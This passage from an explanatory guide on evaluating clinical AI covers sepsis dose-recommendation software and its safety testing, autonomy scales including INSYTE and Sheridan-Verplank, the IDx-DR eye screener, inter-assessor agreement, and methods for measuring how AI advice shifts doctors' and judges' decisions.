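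| Fluid overload | Blood pressure 75 or above, more than 10 litres accumulated, central venous pressure 15 or above | More than 240 ml of fluid an hour | 37% of 9,409 |

The AI Clinician made fewer unsafe recommendations than doctors in every scenario except the one with probable lack of fluid, where the difference was not statistically significant. Doctors made an unsafe choice at 21,489 of the 984,269 decision points (2.2%), and the AI Clinician did so at 20,079 (2.0%).

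The researchers trained the safer version described earlier by subtracting 30 points from the reward for each unsafe decision, a penalty they chose by trial and error. Unsafe recommendations fell to 18,929 (1.9%), 12% fewer than the doctors' total. The new policy recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, possibly to avoid leaving low blood pressure untreated.

The improvement is real but modest, because a penalty in the reward discourages unsafe recommendations without prohibiting them. One likely reason some remain is that the policy gives one treatment per state, and patients with quite different blood pressures may share a state. A hospital that wants to exclude a dangerous dose altogether should have the software check each recommendation against the patient's actual measurements and withhold any that break a rule.

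The doctors' rates of "unsafe" choices also need careful interpretation. Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors sometimes made these choices deliberately, for example by tolerating low blood pressure in a patient who was otherwise fairly well, or by raising it in a patient with certain brain haemorrhages. Some dying patients probably remained in the data despite the researchers' efforts to exclude them. The significance tests treated the decisions as independent, although many came from the same patients, and the comparison used the training records rather than new ones.

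An off-policy evaluation in the same study gave median values of 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for doctors. Festor and colleagues conclude that the penalty did not substantially reduce performance. But if rewards still ran from −100 to +100, a value of 99.5 would mean almost every patient survived, and 0 would mean about half of the doctors' patients died, far more than in the original study. The counts of unsafe recommendations are much better evidence than these values.

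### Vasopressin and other recent work

The largest recent study, OVISS, addresses a narrower question. Doctors usually treat septic shock with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may add a second one, vasopressin, but trials have not established when. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2025) describes a reinforcement learner trained to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. It was trained on the records of 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals, and the main tests used 10,217 patients at 227 other US hospitals. The reward combined survival in hospital with shorter-term measures such as blood pressure and the norepinephrine dose.

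| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (micrograms per kilogram per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

*Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports that the rule departs sharply from practice and that its typical starting dose is below the 0.25 to 0.50 that current guidelines recommend. The reward estimated by weighted importance sampling was 31 points higher for the rule than for practice (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). In an analysis that adjusted for how ill patients were over time, the odds of death were 19% lower when doctors' actions matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

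Kalimouttou and colleagues tested these results harder than most earlier studies did. For example, they checked whether matching the rule was associated with dying in an odd-numbered hour rather than an even-numbered one, which it could not plausibly affect, and found no association. But the association with survival weakened and was no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour steps, equal weights for the parts of the reward, or a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99.

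Kalimouttou and colleagues also calculated that an unrecorded variable could explain the whole association if it was linked to both following the rule and death by a factor of about 1.46 each. The model did not include the source of the infection, which could conceivably have an effect of that size. They call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside.

Previous trials give another reason for caution. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians reading AI studies, notes that randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs found a relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. A relative risk is not directly comparable with an odds ratio, but the benefit in OVISS is larger than those trials would suggest. Confounding could explain the gap, as could the rule's timing, which most trials did not test.

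Much of the research on sepsis may have a separate problem, a small misalignment in the timing of patient data that gives a program information from after the moment of decision. For example, if the summary for a time step includes a blood pressure taken after the nurse gave a drug, the program has data on the drug's effect before it recommends the drug. Test data with the same misalignment will not reveal the error. Developments Today's *Researchers identify a hidden error in sepsis AI research* describes an analysis in *npj Digital Medicine* that found the error in most reinforcement learning papers on sepsis from the past decade, including the researchers' own. In their simulations, the flawed systems recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states, and after correction, reinforcement learning neither raised nor lowered mortality.

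Tests on new patients remain rare. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026 in which programs learned from existing records. Only three studies tested their models in a prospective trial with people, and one of those trials involved insulin for diabetes. Two other studies used a simulator, and the remaining 45 relied entirely on old records.

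A randomised trial called VASSPR is relevant to the advice in OVISS but does not test its software. According to the *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* trial, hospitals follow one of two strategies, starting vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of either 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute. Doctors can still depart from the strategy for an individual patient. If the lower threshold saves lives, the result will support starting early in general, but it will not show that a rule which weighs many measurements every hour does better than a single dose threshold that a doctor can remember.

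### An order for the tests

A hospital considering the dose adviser should begin with tests that expose nobody to its advice, and continue only while the results justify it.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Old records | Whether the policy is close enough to past treatment to evaluate, and promising enough to pursue | The results of treatments doctors rarely gave, and the effect of unrecorded differences between patients |
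| Hazard checks | How often the software recommends something experts consider dangerous | Dangers nobody listed, and whether the rest of the advice helps |
| Silent running | Whether the software works with live data and current patients | Any effect on patients, since nobody sees the advice |
| Randomised trial | Whether patients do better when doctors receive the advice | Results in different hospitals or with a later version |

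When testing on patient records, the supplier should report the effective sample size beside every estimate, and include the same estimate for a policy of giving no drugs. If that policy scores well, the method is probably selecting healthy patients. An engineer should also compare the time of each measurement with the time of the dose it supposedly informed. The hazard checks can use the same records, preferably from patients whose data were not used in training, and should include the hospital's own list of dangerous doses.

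In silent running, the software makes recommendations for current patients but does not show them to anyone involved in their care. Penda Health's tool ran this way for clinicians in its control group. Silent running can reveal problems that don't show up in tidy historical data. For example, Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge that their software was given some laboratory results that doctors would not yet have had when choosing a dose.

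A month of silent running with no dangerous recommendations is encouraging but limited evidence of safety. If 1,000 recommendations were independent and none were dangerous, the true rate of dangerous recommendations could still be as high as 0.3%. But these recommendations come from only about 56 patients, and even if none of those patients had a problem, the system could still make a dangerous recommendation for up to 5% of patients.

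Only a randomised trial can show whether the adviser saves lives, because chance, rather than how ill patients are, determines whose doctors receive the advice. Such a trial tests the software together with doctors' responses to it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studies those responses separately. A trial would need about 6,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 20% to 18% at the usual 5% significance level. At 56 patients a month, this hospital would take about 18 years to recruit both groups, so it would have to run the trial jointly with dozens of other hospitals.

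## Assigning a level of autonomy

Dozens of hospitals running a joint trial of the dose adviser would have to agree on how much the software may do without a doctor. People usually describe this as a level of autonomy, a step on an ordered scale of how people and a system divide work and control. Porter and colleagues trace such scales back to a 1950s classification of factory automation, and list later ones for cars, ships, farms, mines, railways and spacecraft. The scales rank different things, so the same tool can be low on one and high on another.

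### What the main scales put in order

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, sets out one of the oldest autonomy scales still in use. It has ten levels. At level 1, a person makes every choice. The computer works out the options at level 2, suggests one of them at level 3, and at level 4 selects an action that the person may or may not take. At level 5 it acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person stops it in time. From level 7 up, the computer does the whole job. Afterwards, it reports everything it did at level 7, reports only when asked at level 8, and at level 9 reports only what it judges the person should know. At level 10 it also decides whether to do the job at all.

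The dose adviser fits level 4, because it selects one dose and the doctor may or may not order it. The scan reader has no clear place on the scale, because it never selects an action. Anyone quoting a level should also give the version of the scale, because the definitions differ. In the list that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, for example, a level 3 computer narrows the options to a few instead of suggesting one.

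Festor and colleagues' five levels, written for clinical software, describe how closely a doctor supervises the software and who is responsible for the result.

| Level | Division of work | Example with drug doses | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | Standard care | Human |
| 1 | AI suggests decisions | Clinicians can see a recommended dose | Human |
| 2 | AI decides, with constant human oversight | Software changes doses while doctors keep checking | Human |
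| 3 | AI decides, with a human available as backup | Software changes doses and alerts someone when it is unsure | AI |
| 4 | AI decides, with no human backup | Software changes doses alone | AI |

Both hospital tools are at level 1. Festor and colleagues place stroke detection there, and the dose adviser matches their example of a recommendation that clinicians can see. The dose adviser would move to level 2 if nurses gave each recommended dose while a doctor continuously reviewed the output and could step in.

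They expect a fault in a level 1 system to do little damage because they assume the team can manage without the system. In the hospital from the first section where doctors changed 300 of 1,000 orders after seeing the recommended dose, a fault could reach many patients even though the tool would still be at level 1. The last column of the table is also hard to take literally. Software can't pay compensation or lose a licence, so at levels 3 and 4 the responsibility has to fall on the company or hospital behind it.

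The American Medical Association (AMA) sorts AI by the work it does for a doctor, using three classes that accompany the procedure codes US doctors use for billing. Assistive software detects something relevant without analysing it. Augmentative software analyses or measures data to give a clinically meaningful output. In both classes, a doctor still has to interpret the result. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion without a doctor taking part at the time.

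The scan reader is probably augmentative. The dose adviser is harder to place, because the AMA divides its autonomous class into three levels, and the lowest covers software that only offers options for diagnosis or treatment. A doctor can contest those options, and nothing happens until the doctor acts. The dose adviser fits this description fairly well, so it could arguably belong to the AMA's top class even though it is at level 1 on Festor's scale.

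Many later scales follow SAE J3016, the scale for cars, which runs from a driver who does everything to a vehicle that needs no driver. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel adapt it to AI agents in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. A system at A.0 can act only as its principal dictates, and one at A.5 performs every task without oversight. As the levels rise between these, the system performs more of the tasks and the principal steps in less often. Both hospital tools fit A.1, where the system automates a single task and a person directly oversees everything else.

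Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score efficacy, a system's ability to change its surroundings, separately from autonomy, on a scale from E.0 to E.5. The score depends on the size of the effect and on whether the system works in a simulation, through people, or directly on the physical world. If the dose adviser's effect counts as "intermediate", meaning substantial and lasting, the adviser scores E.3 while a doctor orders every dose and E.4 once it controls an infusion pump.

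In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang define five levels of autonomy by the user's role, from level 1 to level 5: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Their example is an agent, with the same model and tools at every level, writing a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy. The agent might ask a consultant what the report should achieve, whereas it would pick a format itself and ask an approver only to confirm it. An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, but cannot give the agent any instructions.

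The role names can mislead. The dose adviser belongs at level 1, because the doctor runs the treatment and the adviser carries out none of it. The doctor does approve every dose it recommends, but a level 4 approver supervises an agent that plans and carries out the work, stopping only at obstacles or before consequential actions. *Defining AI Agents* also describes a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues that names the AI's role instead of the user's, so "consultant" refers to the AI at level 2 on that scale and to the user at level 3 on Feng and colleagues' scale.

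| Scale | What increases along it | Scan reader | Dose adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, 1 to 10 | The computer's control over an action, then its freedom not to report it | No clear place | 4 |
| Festor and colleagues, 0 to 4 | Freedom from clinical supervision | 1 | 1 |
| AMA, three classes | How much of the interpretation the software does | Augmentative | Augmentative or autonomous |
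| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, A.0 to A.5 | Share of tasks done without the principal | A.1 | A.1 |
| Feng and colleagues, 1 to 5 | The user's withdrawal from the work | 1 | 1 |

The scales based mainly on the operator's role give the two tools the same level. Only the Sheridan and Verplank and AMA scales, which take the kind of output into account, assign different levels to a flag and a recommended dose.

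### INSYTE's eight scores

INSYTE gives a system a profile instead of an overall level. An assessor scores the system from 0 to 5 on eight dimensions, plots the scores on a radar chart with one axis for each dimension, and joins the points to form the profile. With six possible scores on each dimension, there are 6⁸, or 1,679,616, possible profiles.

Porter and colleagues show this with versions of the telephone assistant CLARA. CLARA 1 follows a script, while CLARA 4 consists of several language-model agents and can also order tests, book scans and prescribe medicine.

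| Dimension | Meaning of a high score | CLARA 1 | CLARA 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | People stated little about how to reach the objective | 1 | 4 |
| Adaptiveness | The system copes with many kinds of uncertainty and change | 1 | 4 |
| Breadth | It performs many types of task | 1 | 4 |
| Depth | Its tasks have many complex steps | 2 | 5 |
| Environmental diversity | It deals with many kinds of people, objects and rules | 1 | 4 |
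| Environmental dynamism | Its surroundings change often, quickly and substantially | 1 | 3 |
| Independence from intervention | People seldom need to step in | 4 | 5 |
| Independence from oversight | People seldom check on it | 2 | 1 |

The scores for intervention and oversight move in opposite directions. CLARA 4 scores higher on independence from intervention, but clinicians watch it more closely because its orders and prescriptions need checking. A single combined scale could not show both changes. The 5 for intervention is generous, because a 5 means that the system works without human intervention in all its intended uses, whereas a clinician signs off CLARA 4's orders where regulations require it.

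INSYTE's descriptions of the two independence dimensions are, in shortened form:

| Level | Independence from intervention | Independence from oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Needs continuous intervention to work at all | Needs continuous monitoring |
| 1 | Needs frequent intervention, or only informs a human decision | Needs regular checks during operation |
| 2 | Needs occasional intervention to work at its best, or directs a human decision | Needs checks only in exceptional cases, usually at its own request |
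| 3 | Needs minimal intervention, and only in extended operation | Needs an assessment after each mission |
| 4 | Needs only occasional intervention, even in extended operation | Needs regular audits afterwards |
| 5 | Needs none in any intended use | Needs an audit only after an accident or incident |

The scan reader scores 1 for intervention because its flag informs the doctor, and the dose adviser scores 2 because it tells the doctor what to do. Both score 0 for oversight because a doctor sees every flag and every recommended dose, as in Porter and colleagues' example of level 0, a system that presents every output to an operator in real time. An assessor could defend a 1 for the dose adviser, since a check every four hours is regular rather than continuous. When the choice between two neighbouring levels is unclear, the journal version of INSYTE lets assessors choose the higher one to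 avoid underestimating the risk.

The scores for intervention come from INSYTE's table of levels, which doesn't match the explanation in its text. The table places systems that inform at level 1 and systems that direct at level 2, one level lower than the text does. The dose adviser is one level above the scan reader under either numbering. The mismatch is in both the preprint and the accepted journal version, and Porter and colleagues still list the 2025 journal article on the INSYTE website as the version to cite. The table is the better guide because it describes all six levels together, but a hospital should record which numbering it used.

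Deciding what counts as the system's objective is harder, and an assessor who doesn't state it can justify either of two scores for intervention. CLARA 1, which also flags cases for a clinician, gets 4 because nobody takes part in the call. The scan reader could likewise get 4 because nobody takes part in producing the flag. The lower score makes more sense if the objective is to help a doctor diagnose a stroke, since the doctor reads every scan.

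On the ward where the dose adviser controls infusion pumps and a doctor reads a summary each morning, its scores would rise to about 4 for intervention and 3 for oversight. It would be supervised like a level 3 system on Festor's scale but would not qualify as one, because level 3 requires a system to detect when its output may be wrong and request help, which the dose adviser cannot do.

### Eye screening without a doctor

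Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness, but early treatment prevents much of that blindness. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, checks for retinopathy in photographs taken at ordinary clinics. In April 2018 it became the first device the FDA authorised to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the images.

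A staff member takes two photographs of each eye. If the photographs are good enough, the software reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or that the patient doesn't and should be screened again in 12 months.

Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind the system, published the main trial with colleagues in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary care sites. The camera operators had no experience photographing eyes and received four hours of training. For comparison, specialist photographers took wider, stereoscopic photographs and a scan of the retina's layers, and an independent reading centre graded them. The main analysis covered the 819 people who had both a result from the software and a grade from the centre.

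| Software's result | More than mild retinopathy | No more than mild retinopathy |
|---|---|---|
| See a specialist | 173 | 65 |
| Screen again in 12 months | 25 | 556 |

The software caught 173 of 198 cases, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and cleared 556 of the 621 people without the condition, a specificity of 89.5%. The published estimates differ slightly, at 87.2% and 90.7%. Both published estimates exceeded the trial's goals of 85% and 82.5%, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be a little below the goal. The software gave no result for another 33 people whose comparison images the reading centre could grade.

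The software decides whether somebody with diabetes sees an eye specialist now or waits a year. It doesn't choose who gets screened, pick a treatment or look for other eye diseases. It also acts more independently when the result is negative. A specialist examines the people it refers, so the 65 false alarms would each lead to an unnecessary appointment. But nobody has to review the 581 negative results, and 25 of those people (4.3%) had the disease. In routine use, they would wait a year believing they were fine.

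Like the scan reader, IDx-DR was trained with experts' labels, from which its detectors learned what signs of damage look like. It would therefore score about 3 on underspecification, below the dose adviser's 4. It would score about 4 on independence from intervention, by analogy with CLARA, and about 4 on independence from oversight if the clinic audits its results regularly. It belongs to the AMA's autonomous class, and the US billing code for this kind of eye screening includes the word "autonomous". Level 3 is the closest match on Festor's scale, but the fit is awkward because IDx-DR issues a result and doesn't treat anyone.

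A narrow system trained on labels can rank this high because the scales place systems higher for working without an operator, not for doing a difficult task. Working without an operator is also easier to justify when the system is narrow. IDx-DR looks for one disease in photographs from a specified camera, and researchers could check every result against a respected reference standard. The dose adviser has no such standard, so a hospital has less evidence for letting it work alone.

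### The trouble with one number, and its uses

A single scale combines properties that can vary separately. Festor and colleagues' level 3 combines software that acts directly on the patient with a doctor who no longer watches all the time. Suppose the dose adviser sets the doses, nurses give them without question, and no doctor looks until morning. The supervision fits level 3, but the software doesn't act directly on the patient, so the arrangement falls between levels. Porter and colleagues similarly criticize Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale for putting freedom from intervention and freedom from oversight on one axis. Carmakers have run into the problem too, and use terms such as "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" because regulators' treatment of Level 3 is uncertain.

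The same level number can also mean different things in different industries. Porter and colleagues point out that a Level 3 car has a human ready to take back control, while a Level 3 ship, on a maritime scale, does not. A hospital that bought software from a company with a background in shipping could easily misread "level 3" in the contract.

A low level of autonomy does not mean low risk, and assuming that it does is the most dangerous way to misread the levels. A supplier may describe a tool as "just" level 1 even though it was loosely specified and works in a fast-changing ward. One of INSYTE's evaluators gave the example of a hospital administrative tool that looks harmless but influences clinical decisions without adequate supervision. Festor and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from risk, since failing to mow a lawn properly matters far less than failing to keep a car in its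 lane on a motorway. A name that suggests more autonomy can also mislead people about risk. Research cited by Porter and colleagues found that calling a Level 2 driving system "Autopilot" made people think it safer than they had reason to.

Defenders of single scales have a good practical argument, and Porter and colleagues accept part of it. Levels have helped engineers, managers and regulators compare systems, discuss which jobs to automate and plan development. Few members of a hospital board would study eight scores for each of 30 products, but the whole board could understand a proposal to move the dose adviser from level 1 to level 2. A rule can also set a requirement for a level, such as a second test before any product reaches level 3. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would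 have to apply again after changing the agent's tools or environment.

INSYTE's designers suggest that regulators and insurers could use its profiles to calculate an overall risk score. That would bring back much of the problem with using a single number, because somebody would have to decide how many points of oversight offset a point of underspecification.

A single number works best for comparing versions of the same product on the same task and the same named scale. If the dose adviser moves from level 1 to level 2 on Festor's scale, it is clear which change to discuss. Comparing the dose adviser with IDx-DR requires separate scores, because IDx-DR would be higher on independence and lower on underspecification. A higher level is not in itself an improvement in either case. Porter and colleagues warn against treating it as one, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable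 unless the system's reach is contained, its capabilities are limited and it is reliably aligned with what people want.

### Whether assessors agree

A level is of little use if it depends on who assigned it. INSYTE's evaluation cannot show whether different people would assign the same level to the same system, because its 16 participants scored different systems, including robotaxis, medical robots and an air traffic control system, and then rated how easy and useful the framework was. In the first round, four of seven people found the process acceptably easy. After revisions, all nine people in the second round did, although "acceptably easy" included the answer "some effort".

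There are signs that people might assign levels inconsistently. Some evaluators found it hard to choose between levels 2 and 3 on certain dimensions, and one wasn't sure whether the user of a decision-support tool counted as part of the system. A clearer sign is in the worked examples, where Porter and colleagues score four versions of a robot that inspects solar farms. The second and third versions have identical written justifications for underspecification, but one gets level 2 and the other level 3.

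To measure agreement, two assessors have to score the same systems separately, for example by each sorting the same 40 tools into those that advise and those that decide.

| | Assessor B: advises | Assessor B: decides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor A: advises | 26 | 4 | 30 |
| Assessor A: decides | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 30 | 10 | 40 |

They agree on 26 + 6 = 32 tools, or 80%. But each of them calls 75% of the tools "advises". If they assigned the labels at random in those proportions, both would choose "advises" for 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of tools and "decides" for 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%, which makes 62.5% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the section on expert labels used to compare readers, is therefore

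κ = (0.80 − 0.625) ÷ (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.47

This counts as "moderate" agreement under a widely used rule of thumb. If agreement were still 80% but the two labels were evenly split, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.60.

The table shows that the assessors agreed on only six of the 14 tools that at least one of them put in the "decides" group. This is more worrying than the kappa, because a hospital would most want extra tests and supervision for tools in this group, and the other eight would get different treatment depending on who filled in the form.

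Forty tools are also too few for a precise estimate. The approximate 95% confidence interval for this kappa runs from 0.14 to 0.80, which covers anything from poor to very good agreement. A margin of 0.1 either way would take about 440 tools. No single hospital has that many, but several hospitals could pool their assessments or write short descriptions of invented systems for people to score.

For scales with more than two levels, a weighted kappa is more suitable because it counts large disagreements more heavily. On INSYTE's scale from 0 to 5, a one-level difference could count a fifth as much as a five-level difference. Two assessors who often differ by one level would then have a much higher kappa than two who often differ by four.

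Feng and colleagues propose testing the agent itself to reduce the reliance on judgement. In their "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is rated level 5. If not, a user offers approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration until the agent succeeds, and the record of that help determines its level. The procedure gives assessors the same evidence, but it measures how much help an agent needs to do well, not how much its designer lets it do alone. A badly made agent that runs without consulting anyone would fail the first round and could be rated level 1.

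To make disagreement less likely, a hospital should give both assessors the same written account of the task, the objective, the ward and the people on duty before they score the system. The account should say whether it describes the intended use or what staff actually do. INSYTE is meant for the intended use, so a second scoring based on observed practice would show how much the two differ. When the assessors disagree, their written reasons are more useful than an average of their scores. If one gave the dose adviser a 0 for oversight because a doctor must approve each dose, and the other gave it a 2 because doctors on the night shift look only at unusual ones, the disagreement comes from a problem with practice on the ward rather than with the form.

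## Measuring how far advice changes human decisions

A system's level of autonomy does not show whether a doctor would have decided differently without the software, so a hospital has to measure influence separately. One shortcut is to count how often the doctor's final decision matches the software's advice, because the records already contain both.

Suppose the hospital does this for the two invented tools. Doctors' final decisions match the scan reader's output in 950 of 1,000 cases and the dose adviser's in 700 of 1,000, which makes the scan reader look more influential. The hospital then hides the output from doctors in another 1,000 cases for each tool and counts the matches again.

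| | Scan reader | Dose adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that match, output shown | 950 of 1,000 | 700 of 1,000 |
| Decisions that match, output hidden | 930 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |
| Rise in matching | 2 percentage points | 40 percentage points |

Doctors rarely depart from the scan reader's advice, mainly because they look at the same image and reach the same answer. Showing them its output raises agreement by only 2 points. Showing them the dose adviser's output raises agreement by 40 points, although they follow its advice less often.

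### Comparing decisions with and without advice

Let *D*(1) be a doctor's decision after seeing the advice, and *D*(0) the same doctor's unaided decision on the same case. The advice influenced that case if *D*(1) differs from *D*(0). Nobody can observe both, since a doctor who has seen a recommendation cannot go back to not having seen it. A hospital can, however, compare two groups of similar cases:

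influence on matching = share of decisions that match when the advice is shown − share that match when it is hidden

The result is a net figure and can understate how many decisions changed. The scan reader's 2 points could mean that, out of 1,000 answers, 20 changed to agree with the software and none changed the other way. At the other extreme, all 70 disagreements could have become agreements while 50 agreements became disagreements, so that 120 answers changed. For the dose adviser, at least 400 orders in 1,000 changed. The number could be much higher, because a dose can move towards the recommendation without reaching it.

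Researchers can also compare the effects of two pieces of advice, for example by recommending a high dose to some doctors and a low dose to others for the same simulated patient. This shows how much the doctors' decisions depend on the content of the advice, but not what they would have done without advice.

### Showing the advice at random

For the comparison to be fair, the software has to produce advice for every case, and whether the doctor sees it has to be random. If doctors could choose when to look at the advice, they might do so mostly for hard cases, and the cases with and without visible advice would then differ in difficulty from the start.

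The hospital can randomise whether doctors see the scan reader's advice for each scan. With the dose adviser it should randomise whole patients, because a dose ordered at noon changes the patient's condition at four o'clock. Under either method, a doctor who has seen 200 recommendations may start to prescribe like the software even when the screen is blank, and the study would then underestimate the software's influence. Clinicians at Penda Health similarly learned to avoid triggering their software's red alerts. Randomising doctors or wards reduces this problem but leaves fewer independent units to compare.

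If the scans are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the scan reader's 2-point rise runs from about −0.1 to 4.1 points, so the scan reader might have no net effect on matching. The hospital would need about 2,200 scans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size. The dose adviser's interval would run from 36 to 44 points if its cases were independent, but many cases come from the same patient, so the interval would be wider.

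### A risk score in a Wisconsin court

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, used this design in a working court. After an arrest, a judge there decides whether to accept a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, or require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risks that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. Another formula uses these scores to recommend one of the two options.

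In the randomised trial that Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave the judge the printout only in even-numbered cases. The clerk numbered cases in order of arrival, so prosecutors could not steer a case into one group. The data cover 1,891 cases, 948 with the printout and 943 without.

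In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) counted how often the judge's decision matched the recommendation. The two matched in 659 of 943 cases (69.9%) without the printout and in 716 of 948 (75.5%) with it, a rise of 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0. Because the judge often made the recommended decision without seeing the recommendation, the 75.5% match rate alone would overstate how much the recommendation changed decisions.

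The overall mix of decisions hardly moved, with 705 signature bonds in each group. Comparing only the totals would have missed two shifts in opposite directions. Where the formula recommended cash bail, the judge required it in 43% of cases without the printout and 52% with it. Where the formula recommended a signature bond, cash bail fell from 15% to 11%.

Totals can also hide differences between groups. Women received signature bonds in 79% of cases without the printout and 84% with it, while the share for men fell from 74% to 72%. Imai and colleagues treat this difference as only suggestive because the trial included just 400 women.

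It was harder to find out whether the judge's decisions improved. If a judge requires cash bail, nobody learns whether the person would have come to court on a promise alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues get around this by comparing errors between the groups instead of counting them within each. Of the people who would have come to court on a promise, some received a signature bond, and the rest had to post cash bail unnecessarily. Nobody knows the total, but randomisation makes its expected share the same in both groups, so it cancels out:

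change in unnecessary cash bail = share who received a signature bond and came to court, without the printout − the same share with it

In Imai and colleagues' data, the shares are 487 of 943 (51.64%) and 484 of 948 (51.05%). Unnecessary cash bail therefore rose by about 0.6 percentage points, well within the margin of error of about 4.5 points.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in errors for any of the three risks. The judge also did not reliably override the recommendation in the right cases. Replacing the judge with the formula would probably have made things worse, because in the group without the printout, the formula recommended cash bail for 36% of people and the judge required it for 25%. The language model Llama 3, given the same inputs, was also harsher than the judge. The version published in *PNAS* in 2025 still uses interim data, so the final results could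 differ.

### How far a dose moves

Matching is a crude measure for a quantity such as a dose. If the software recommends 0.30 micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram per minute and a doctor goes from 0.10 to 0.25, the order still does not match, although the advice moved it most of the way. Weight of advice captures this:

weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

In this example, the weight is (0.25 − 0.10) ÷ (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.15 ÷ 0.20 = 0.75, so the doctor moved three quarters of the way from the first dose to the software's recommendation. A weight of 0 means the doctor kept the first dose, and 1 means the doctor adopted the recommended dose.

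The formula fails when the doctor's first dose equals the advice, because it then divides by zero, and it can give extreme values when the two are close. A doctor who starts at 0.29, sees advice of 0.30 and settles on 0.25 gets a weight of −4. Averages can also hide differences between doctors. If half the doctors on a ward ignore the software and the other half copy it, the average is 0.5, the same as on a ward where every doctor moves halfway to the advice, but only the first ward has a group of doctors who would copy a serious error in full.

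The measure also requires people to answer once before they see the advice, and some people change their answer just because they are asked twice. A hospital can check for this by asking a control group to choose a dose twice without showing them any advice in between.

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) used the formula in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a study of 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward. The ward had a mannequin, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, the doctors chose doses, saw a recommendation and chose again. The researchers had written all the advice themselves, and a third of it was dangerous, with extreme underdosing or overdosing.

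The doctors changed at least one dose in 105 of 228 cases (46%). They said they would stop a machine that was about to give the recommended treatment for 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. But the weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations, and vasopressor doses moved further on average after unsafe advice (0.08) than after safe advice (0.01). A doctor can refuse an unsafe recommendation and still choose a dose closer to it than before, so a hospital that records only refusals would miss some of the advice's influence.

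In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) compared different doctors on the same patients, so they didn't need to ask each doctor for a dose before showing the advice. Each of 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed for 16 patients on a computer, the first four for practice. For each of the other 12, the doctor saw the patient's data alone or with one of three additions: the doses other doctors had given similar patients, the AI Clinician's recommended doses, or those recommended doses with an explanation.

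| Information added | Shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

These are absolute differences from the doses of doctors who saw only the patient's data, so a shift in either direction counts as positive. Ordinary variation between doctors would therefore produce a shift above zero even if the information had no effect. Such variation could account for much of the 90 ml shift in the second row, since the first row shows a shift of 70 ml that was not statistically significant. The experiment is good evidence that the recommendations influenced prescribing, but the effect was probably smaller than the table shows.

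### Overrides and partial acceptance

Hospitals often monitor the override rate, the share of cases in which a person sees the advice and decides something else. The rate is easy to calculate, but a low rate doesn't necessarily mean that a tool has a strong influence on decisions. Of the two invented tools, the dose adviser has more influence than the scan reader, even though its override rate is 30% and the scan reader's is 5%.

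The rate also counts every departure from the advice as a rejection. Sivaraman and colleagues tested this with 228 critical-care physicians, who each chose treatments for four to six difficult sepsis cases from a grid of fluid and vasopressor options. The researchers' software used data on similar past patients to estimate the risk of death. It gave advice on all but one of each physician's cases. The researchers picked that one at random to see what physicians did unaided.

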